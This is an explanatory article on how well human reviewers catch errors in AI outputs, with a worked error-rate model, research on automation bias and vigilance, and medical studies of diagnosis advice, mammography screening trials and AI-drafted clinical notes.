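# Low-Effort Human Relays in AI Safeguards and What Their Review Catches

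## How human review is meant to work and how to measure it

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, translation agencies and software firms use it as a safeguard because they expect that AI will sometimes be wrong and that a person who looks at each output will stop most of the mistakes. How many mistakes reviewers stop varies widely, and few organisations that rely on them could give a figure.

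Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to draft replies to tenants' emails, and an assistant can send, edit or discard each draft. A tenant asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The model's draft gives the notice period as one month, but the lease requires two. The assistant will find and fix the mistake if he opens the lease, but if he just reads the draft, thinks it sounds fine and clicks send, the tenant will plan her move around the wrong date. In either case he is the relayer, the person who passes an AI output on to the world, whether or not they check it. The agency's log will look much the same too, showing an email sent with human approval.

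Looser arrangements are also called human oversight. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each action, from a person on the loop, who sets limits in advance and can veto actions within them. A person out of the loop learns of actions afterwards or never. Ghanem adds that an operator without the competence, information and time for a decision "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this situation fictional human oversight, where the reviewer exists on paper but has no practical capacity to judge independently.

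### Too little time, skill or interest

Suppose the assistant has twenty seconds for each email. He will still catch a misspelt name because it is visible in the draft, but he will miss a wrong notice period because finding the lease to check it takes two minutes. Rushed reviewers miss errors that are slow to check, and they catch more of them when they have more time.

Suppose a reviewer has a whole afternoon to check a model's draft email but doesn't know that fixed-term and rolling tenancies can follow different rules. The model has applied the rule for one to the other. He opens the lease, sees that the number in the draft matches, and sends the email. An unskilled reviewer misses conceptual errors like this one however hard they try, and extra time helps very little. They may also change a correct draft because it looks wrong to them.

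An uninterested reviewer accepts nearly everything, including errors that are easy to spot, and spends about the same time on a draft whatever its length or difficulty. The job can produce this state of mind. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) described monitoring as "very boring but very responsible" when the monitor has no chance to use or keep up a skill.

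Real reviewers often suffer from two of these at once. A rushed reviewer and a bored one look alike because both work fast and approve a lot, but giving them more time distinguishes them, since only the rushed reviewer will use it. Kasneci and Kasneci also list missing evidence and missing authority among the defects of oversight. These mostly contribute to the same causes. An assistant who can't access the leases is in the same position as one who never has time to open them, and an assistant whose manager complains about every edit will soon stop making any.

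### The arithmetic of review

Every output is right or wrong before review, and the reviewer either accepts it or changes it (a rejection counts here as a change). Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone looks. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops. The false correction rate, f, is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. Four outcomes follow, with these shares of the total:

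| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | p(1 − c), a missed error | pc, a caught error |
| AI output is right | (1 − p)(1 − f), a good output passed on | (1 − p)f, a good output spoiled |

The remaining error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong after review, is the sum of the missed errors and the spoiled outputs:

remaining error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

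Here is what that gives for 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 6 |
| Good outputs spoiled | 19 | 19.8 |
| Errors after review | 49 | 25.8 |

With the weaker model, the reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 19, so a thousand checks leave one fewer error. With the better model, the same reviewer raises the number of errors from 10 to about 26. The reviewer spoils nearly the same number of outputs in both columns, because that number depends on how many outputs were correct before review, and the better model produces only slightly more correct outputs. In general, review lowers the error count only if pc is greater than (1 − p)f, or equivalently, if p is greater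 than f/(c + f). For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%.

A bored reviewer who accepts every output has a catch rate and a false correction rate of zero. This reviewer removes no errors and adds none, so the error rate stays the same.

The formula treats every caught error as corrected, although a reviewer can replace one mistake with another. It also gives all errors equal weight, though they are seldom equally harmful. With the better model, the reviewer stops 4 errors and introduces about 20, so the review is still worthwhile if each error caught would have done more than five times the harm of each error added. For example, the agency should keep its reviewer if the 4 errors are wrong notice periods that would have cost tenants a month's rent and the 20 are wrong office hours.

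### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of all AI outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer changes or rejects. In the notation above, it is pc + (1 − p)f. It is the easiest figure to collect because it doesn't require knowing which outputs were right. A low rate can be mistaken for a sign of rubber-stamping.

If a model errs in 1% of its outputs, a perfect reviewer has the same override rate as one who rewrites 1% of drafts at random. Over 1,000 outputs, the perfect reviewer catches all 10 errors. The random one would catch, on average, a tenth of one error and spoil nearly 10 good drafts.

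The override rate becomes informative once the model's error rate, p, is known. Overrides include every catch, so the catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by p. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and its reviewers override 0.5% of its outputs, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if any of those overrides were mistaken. Ghanem proposes this comparison as a routine check and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing. That is right over a long run but can be unfair over a short one. If a model errs once in a thousand outputs, there is about an 82% chance that a batch of 200 contains no errors for even a perfect reviewer to correct.

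### Measuring the catch rate

To measure a catch rate, somebody has to know whether each output is correct. Experts can recheck a sample after the reviewer has finished, but the sample has to be large when errors are rare. A thousand outputs from a model that errs 1% of the time contain about ten errors, too few to estimate a reviewer's catch rate with much precision.

An alternative is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and measure whether reviewers notice them. Both Ghanem and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking how many of these errors reviewers find and how long they spend on each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system already used in airports, Threat Image Projection, which superimposes a fictitious gun or bomb on the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener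 who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

A careful example comes from breast screening. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms under invented names into the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists. Half showed cancer and half did not, so the test measured both misses and false alarms. The 14 specialists who took part had 5 to 30 years of experience, and none reported noticing a planted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers and raised a false alarm on 20% of the healthy cases. These figures don't estimate how well people review AI, because the radiologists searched the scans themselves, with computer-generated marks as an aid, rather than approving a finished verdict. The method transfers well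 to AI review, but 50 planted cancers is a small sample, so the 30% miss rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way.

Applying the formula to those rates shows the problem with counting all errors alike. In 1,000 mammograms of which 10 show cancer, the radiologists would miss 3 cancers and raise about 198 false alarms, or about 201 errors in total. Giving everyone the all-clear without reading the scans would produce only 10 errors. Reading mammograms is still worthwhile because a missed cancer is much worse than a second appointment.

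Seeding can overstate how many of an AI's own errors a reviewer catches. People tend to invent errors that people can see, while the model's own errors may be plausible in just the way that fools a reader. Ghanem suggests correcting for this with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the rate at which a reviewer misses the AI's own errors divided by the rate at which the same reviewer misses independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer and the model fail independently. Suppose the 40% catch rate in the worked example came from seeded errors, and the ratio is 1.25. The reviewer then misses 75% of the model's real errors, and the weaker model's 50 errors become 56 or 57 after review, instead of the 49 in the table. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no such ratio for human reviewers, but it predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the AI's answer before forming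 their own, as they do in most reviews.

Seeds can also change the behaviour they are used to measure. Becker and colleagues found in laboratory searches that adding known targets made people better at finding the real ones, provided the two looked alike. An organisation that seeds heavily during an audit and then stops may therefore record a higher catch rate than its reviewers sustain afterwards. Evans and colleagues kept their seeds sparse for this reason, but the share of scans with cancer still rose from about 0.3% to about 1%.

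### How monitoring wears people down

Psychologists identified most of the ways reviewers fail long before language models, by studying pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners. In a 1997 survey of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on a machine "misuse" and said it results in monitoring failures and biased decisions.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong, falls under biased decisions. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert to shut off an engine, and every pilot who received it did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would never shut off an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce the power to idle. Reviewers' accounts of their own checking are therefore poor evidence of how they actually check. The European Union's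 AI Act names automation bias as a tendency that human overseers must be able to keep in mind.

Complacency is a failure of monitoring in which people detect fewer faults when a machine does the work than when they do it by hand, usually because the machine has been reliable. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. Near the end of the session, the device failed to flag a conflict, and considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device. Ghanem, drawing on a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices and resist training.

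Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 finding that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plant managers traditionally responded by making operators write down the readings at intervals, but Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same objection applies to a compulsory tick-box on an approval screen.

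A draft email stays on the screen until the reviewer acts, unlike the signals in Mackworth's kind of task, which come and go. Reviewers can still miss errors when the errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with untrained volunteers, who searched for as long as they liked for tools in cluttered images designed to resemble X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when about 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), a review that covers the experiment, gives the lowest share of images containing a tool as 2%, but either figure fits the pattern of more misses when tools are rarer.

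Trained specialists show the same pattern. Nine months after the last of their planted mammograms, Evans and colleagues had six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session. Half of the scans now showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the second reading took place in a laboratory. But if the radiologists tried harder in either setting, it should have been the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

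People are also more likely to miss the rarer kinds of target within a category. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* uses data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for forbidden objects in luggage. Players spotted an object 92% of the time if its kind appeared in more than 1% of bags, but 27% of the time if its kind appeared in fewer than 0.15%. So a reviewer who sees many ordinary mistakes may still miss most unusual ones.

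Wolfe explains the effect largely as a shift in criterion, because people want more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Misses go up and false alarms go down. The catch rate c and the false correction rate f are therefore not fixed traits of a reviewer, and both are likely to fall as the model improves. Suppose the better model lowers c from 40% to 25% and f from 2% to 1%. Its 10 errors become about 17 after review, which is fewer than the 26 expected at the old rates but still more than with no review.

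Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they were allowed to change their answers. If so, a short delay with an undo button would let people correct many of their misses. That explanation seems more plausible for someone who presses a key hundreds of times an hour than for a radiologist who files a report. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times, and asked them about every four trials whether they had been thinking about something else. Most of the extra misses when targets were rare coincided with mind wandering, although the researchers still allow for some direct effect of rarity.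 The evidence relies on self-reports and a task much duller than most jobs, but it suggests that people lose interest partly because there is so little to find.

Losing skill through lack of practice takes longer than any of this. Bainbridge describes studies of plant operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators needed only a few actions and the output settled smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot and made it oscillate around the target. She argued that skills decay without use, so an expert who spends years watching an automated process may become an inexperienced operator again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. The studies compared novices with experts and did not follow the same people over time, so the decay is her inference, though a reasonable one. She also noted a concern that the first generation of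 monitors relied on skills learned through manual control, which later generations would never acquire.

In the same paper, Bainbridge describes a harder problem that practice can't remove. Firms automate a decision because the machine makes it better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check that the machine has made it well. The operator can judge little more than whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. For the skills that practice can preserve, she suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, or time on a simulator if managers would not take that idea seriously. At the letting agency, that would mean the assistant answering a few emails a day from the lease, with the model switched off.

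## Doctors who receive AI diagnoses and scan readings

Doctors should be among the best reviewers of AI outputs, because they have trained for years in the judgement they are checking and know that a mistake can harm a patient. In experiments that used a form of seeding, mixing wrong advice with right advice, doctors corrected between about a fifth and two-thirds of the wrong advice. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings. These findings are compatible because a screening programme's results depend on how often the AI is wrong and what else it contributes, as well as how often doctors overrule its mistakes.

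### Written cases with advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all finished a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference works. Half of the physicians got the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

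Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

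These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the whole gap came from the flawed cases and was twice as wide there. The score for the top diagnosis on those cases would then be about 62%, or 54% on the adjusted figures. These scores include physicians who never looked at the advice, so they are not quite catch rates. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest did as well as the physicians with unaltered advice, those who read the wrong advice got the top diagnosis right between 38% and 49% of the time. This estimate is rough because the published averages can't confirm either assumption.

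The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, but they probably did. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model made little difference to the diagnostic scores of 50 physicians. If that also held in Pakistan, unaided physicians would have scored closer to 85% than to 73%.

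The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians reliable reviewers, but it can't show how much the course helped, since everyone had taken it. Half of the advice was wrong, so one obvious mistake could make the physicians more wary, an advantage that most reviewers lack. The same physicians might do worse with a model that errs once in fifty cases.

The same group then tested warnings in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians. A cue about the AI's accuracy and a traffic-light signal raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. If the scores in the two trials are comparable, the warnings offset about half of the drop caused by wrong advice in the earlier trial. Such a signal helps only if it tends to change colour when the advice is wrong. Doctors would probably find a wrong diagnosis harder to catch with a green light beside it than with no light.

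### X-rays and mammograms with wrong advice

Studies of scan reading come closer to measuring a true catch rate. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 were internal or emergency medicine doctors, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient description and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions each physician saw were wrong. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

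The label made no significant difference to the diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they relied on it just as much. The pilots in the engine-alert experiment showed the same gap between attitude and behaviour. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who are sceptical of AI will review its advice carefully.

Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% got the diagnosis wrong both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% were wrong both times. The rest must have got one of the two right, so the average catch rate was about 50% for radiologists and 38% for the others. Nothing the researchers recorded about the physicians predicted who would accept wrong advice.

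Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the problem was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A doctor had to know about the blind spot and check it deliberately to reject the advice.

A later experiment did find that experience mattered. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 scans, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

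Together, the experiments allow a comparison of catch rates with the damage that the same reviewers do to correct advice:

| Reviewers | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Review reduces errors only if the advice is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% | 40% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 16% |
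| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column is the threshold f/(c + f), where c is the catch rate and f the false correction rate. (The chest X-ray figures for right advice assume that the 40% and 38% accuracy gaps that Gaube and colleagues report are percentage points.) A quarter of the advice on chest X-rays was wrong. The radiologists got about 20% of diagnoses wrong, but the other doctors got about 34% wrong and would have done better to accept all the advice. In the mammogram experiment, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced readers did little better than if they had accepted every suggestion.

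Those thresholds are probably too high for real clinics. A reader who picks the neighbouring BI-RADS category counts as wrong even when the patient would get the same follow-up. The chest X-ray study took place online with no patient at risk, and its sample leaned towards younger doctors, although some physicians still got all eight X-rays right. But the catch rates fit older work. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites a 2004 mammogram study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which means they caught 52% to 67% of the errors.

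### When the AI gets worse

In the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the share of wrong advice in advance. A working system can also deteriorate, and hospitals count on the doctors who use it to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested that situation. According to the summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last stage, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. This gave the physicians another reason to distrust the system, but they still did not reliably overrule it.

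At the start, the physicians were less accurate than the AI they were checking. Out of 1,000 heart sounds, the AI alone would have got about 100 wrong, and the physicians using it about 190. By the end, the AI would have got all 1,000 wrong, and the physicians about 420. The physicians therefore added about 90 errors when the AI was working well and prevented about 580 when it failed. This is a reasonable case for keeping them as insurance, provided that somebody notices when the AI fails.

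Only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. Yet as a group they were rejecting most of its answers by then. The AI was always wrong in the last stage, so the physicians, who were right 58% of the time, must have overridden it at least that often. In the first stage, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they can't have overridden it more than 29% of the time. Their override rate had therefore at least doubled, although most of them had not concluded that the system had got worse.

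A sudden rise in the override rate is a useful warning sign. According to Neely, the trial's paper recommends that organisations monitor thousands of decisions for patterns that no single reviewer could see. A hospital that logged every disagreement could have spotted the change without relying on a doctor to notice it.

The researchers also had one group form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for preventing automation bias. This did not help overall, and in the last stage the group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The result is surprising because Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

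Neely also notes that the trial was limited to one diagnostic skill, that 38% of the physicians were still in training, and that the failure was more abrupt than most real ones. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so doctors may be even slower to report a system that declines over months.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place in a region where the second radiologist can see what the first decided. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system called Transpara analysed the scan first. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI procedure worked.

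Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots on the image but hid the marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to read the scan before turning them on. For scans in roughly the top 1% by risk, they were instructed to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist who was unsure about any scan could refer it to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together. If Transpara produced no score, the scan went through the usual double reading.

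An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how strongly the scores concentrated the cancers. These are the women in the AI group for whom Transpara produced a score:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
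| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

Of the 16 radiologists who reviewed the scans, 14 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read a scan alone. But they worked fast. To estimate the time saved, Lång and colleagues assume about 50 scans an hour, or a little over a minute each. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the same people worked both with and without AI.

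Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload for the full trial. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, after at least two years of follow-up. These results added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
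| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates that work out to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it passed easily. Whether it reduces them is less certain. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying the trial was too small to show superiority.

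The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval before the next one. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced at the next screening or later, or perhaps never. Finding a slow tumour early can help a woman, or it can lead to treatment she didn't need. Hernström and colleagues' findings are somewhat reassuring, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts than the other group.

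### Why the totals can be good when the catch rate is poor

The Swedish trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, because it compared two complete screening procedures and did not insert deliberately wrong scores. If Transpara gave a cancer a low score and the radiologist agreed, the mistake would show up only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screening, and nothing would distinguish it from a tumour that nobody could have seen.

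Norwegian data allow a rough estimate of how often radiologists find cancers that an AI misses. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran an AI system over old mammograms, including those of 1,254 women whose breast cancer doctors had diagnosed at screening or in the interval afterwards. The AI gave 1,002 of the cancers its top score of 10 and the other 252 a lower score. If every lower score counts as an AI error, the radiologists at the original screening had found 27% of the cancers the AI missed (69 of 252), compared with 88% of those with a top score. The AI and the radiologists thus tended to miss the same cancers. Automation bias can't explain the low figure, because the radiologists had worked in pairs without any AI advice.

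Many of those cancers were probably invisible. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The 27% therefore understates the radiologists' skill, but it still fairly indicates how little a second look protects patients when the AI has missed a tumour.

The same data show why dropping the second reader for most scans need not reduce the number of cancers found. Of the 69 cancers that the radiologists found despite a lower AI score, 21 were picked out by only one of the two readers. A single reader would on average miss half of these, about 10 or 11, which is roughly 1% of the 949 cancers found at screening. The AI also gave its top score to 122 of the 305 interval cancers, which the original screening had not detected. Some of the 122 may not have been visible on the scan, or the AI may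 have marked the wrong place, but the score and marks would need to lead radiologists to only 11 of them to make up for the loss.

A screening programme can benefit from the cancers that the AI flags for a radiologist even if the radiologist rarely finds one that the AI has missed. Laboratory experiments with planted errors mainly measure how well radiologists correct the AI's errors, and they include many more errors than a good system makes. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors misses 240 in 1,000 cases if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but only 16 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

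The Swedish researchers also deliberately used the shift in criterion that Wolfe describes, by showing radiologists a risk score that indicates how rare cancer is among similar scans. Lång and colleagues hoped that a low score would lead to fewer false alarms and a high score to fewer misses. The totals are consistent with this, though the trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. The approach puts the few women who have cancer but a low score at a disadvantage. Their scans go to one radiologist, who finds about one cancer in every 5,000 readings at that level and has just seen a score suggesting there is none.

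Radiologists were much better at stopping the AI's false alarms than at catching the cancers it missed. In the interim analysis, Transpara placed 490 scans in its highest-risk group, and the radiologists called back only 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer. They cleared the other 301 despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. If none of those 301 women had cancer, the radiologists stopped about 85% of the false alarms in that group. Radiologists can examine and dismiss the mark that comes with a false alarm, but they have to find a missed cancer without a mark to guide them.

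Radiologists with AI found more of nearly every type of tumour, but they found only 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 in the group without AI. These tumours can look subtle on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues consider whether the AI tends to score them too low. If it does, the AI errors that reviewers miss would be concentrated in these cancers. However, the difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study did not find lower scores for lobular cancers.

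Other programmes withhold the AI's result from radiologists until they have given their own opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents automation bias in the first reading. But Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies that added AI to a single radiologist found only 4% to 5% more cancers than standard double reading, compared with 29% more in their own trial. They suggest that radiologists may benefit from seeing the AI's scores and marks while they read, although the studies also used different software.

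That benefit may change as radiologists come to trust the AI more. Hernström and colleagues think this growing trust may partly explain why the increase in cancers found rose from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. Lång and colleagues warn that the same trust could turn into over-reliance once the AI has a record of being safe. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, says the results don't support replacing radiologists, because at least one must still read every scan. To check whether that reader stays alert, a programme could use the method that Evans and colleagues used for ordinary mammograms. It would mix in old scans of cancers that the AI had scored low, show radiologists the real scores, and count how many of the cancers they found.

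## Clinicians who sign notes and messages drafted by AI

Doctors and nurses also review AI text they would otherwise write themselves. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for a visit note. A microphone records the conversation with the patient, speech recognition software turns it into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft. The clinician then corrects and approves the draft before it enters the patient's record. For a discharge note or a reply to a patient's message, the model works from written records instead of a recording.

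These clinicians have an advantage over the doctors in the diagnostic experiments. A visit note mostly reports what the clinician has just heard, seen or decided, so she can recognise many mistakes from memory. Two studies, one of emergency discharge notes and one of dictated hospital notes, looked for errors before and after review, which gives a catch rate. Studies at Dutch and Californian hospitals and at Dartmouth measured or estimated only how much text clinicians change. That doesn't show how many errors they catch, because a clinician can rewrite half a note for style and still leave a wrong dose in it.

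### Why omissions are harder to catch

Reading a false statement prompts a clinician to ask whether it is true, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for an omission. To find one, she has to recall the visit, decide what belongs in the note and check that each item is there, which is much of the work of writing the note herself.

Negative findings are a typical example of what AI drafts leave out. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at a Californian health system who use an AI scribe, software that drafts visit notes. Several said they had to add that the patient had denied certain symptoms. If a note on stomach pain doesn't mention black stools, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient had none or nobody asked.

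AI-drafted replies to patients may leave out a question that a clinician would ask. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some changes in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could check the draft sentence by sentence, find nothing false, and still send a poor answer. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimates that clinicians ask about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of drafts by models without special instructions or training. Training the models on examples of good replies raised their rate to 29%.

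Omissions also seem to be more common than invented information in visit notes, though a smaller share of them are dangerous. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 of their own AI drafts. They found an omission in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. They judged that 7 of the 64 omissions and 9 of the 41 inventions could cause serious harm if uncorrected. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a serious error of some kind.

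The pilot can't give a catch rate because the physicians whose review was in question also counted the errors. Any omission they overlooked would be missing from the figures, so the true share is probably above 18%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on the same kind of self-audit and has the same limitation.

Some false statements are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their scribe turned "nebivolol", a heart drug, into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", and that one of its drafts advised a patient to continue chemotherapy. Others look like ordinary chart text. One draft at Davis listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan.

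### Fifty emergency discharge notes

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a drafting tool in a simulated record system at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited the AI's drafts for the same cases in a new order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

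The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six with an omission and one with an invention. The invented text recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. This 83% catch rate comes from a single error, so it mainly shows how noticeable that error was. The physicians had also written up the same case earlier that day, which would have made the invented treatment stand out.

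Song and colleagues also checked the handwritten notes for the items omitted from the drafts. Of the 36 notes (six physicians and six omissions), 21 (58%) lacked the same item as the draft. They conclude that the missing items were probably minor. That is plausible, but a physician who spends about a minute on a note can also forget something important.

In the other 15 notes, the physician had thought the item worth recording. Checking whether the same physician put it back when editing the draft would directly test how well people catch omissions. But the researchers looked only for the invented procedure in the edited notes, so the study has no catch rate for omissions.

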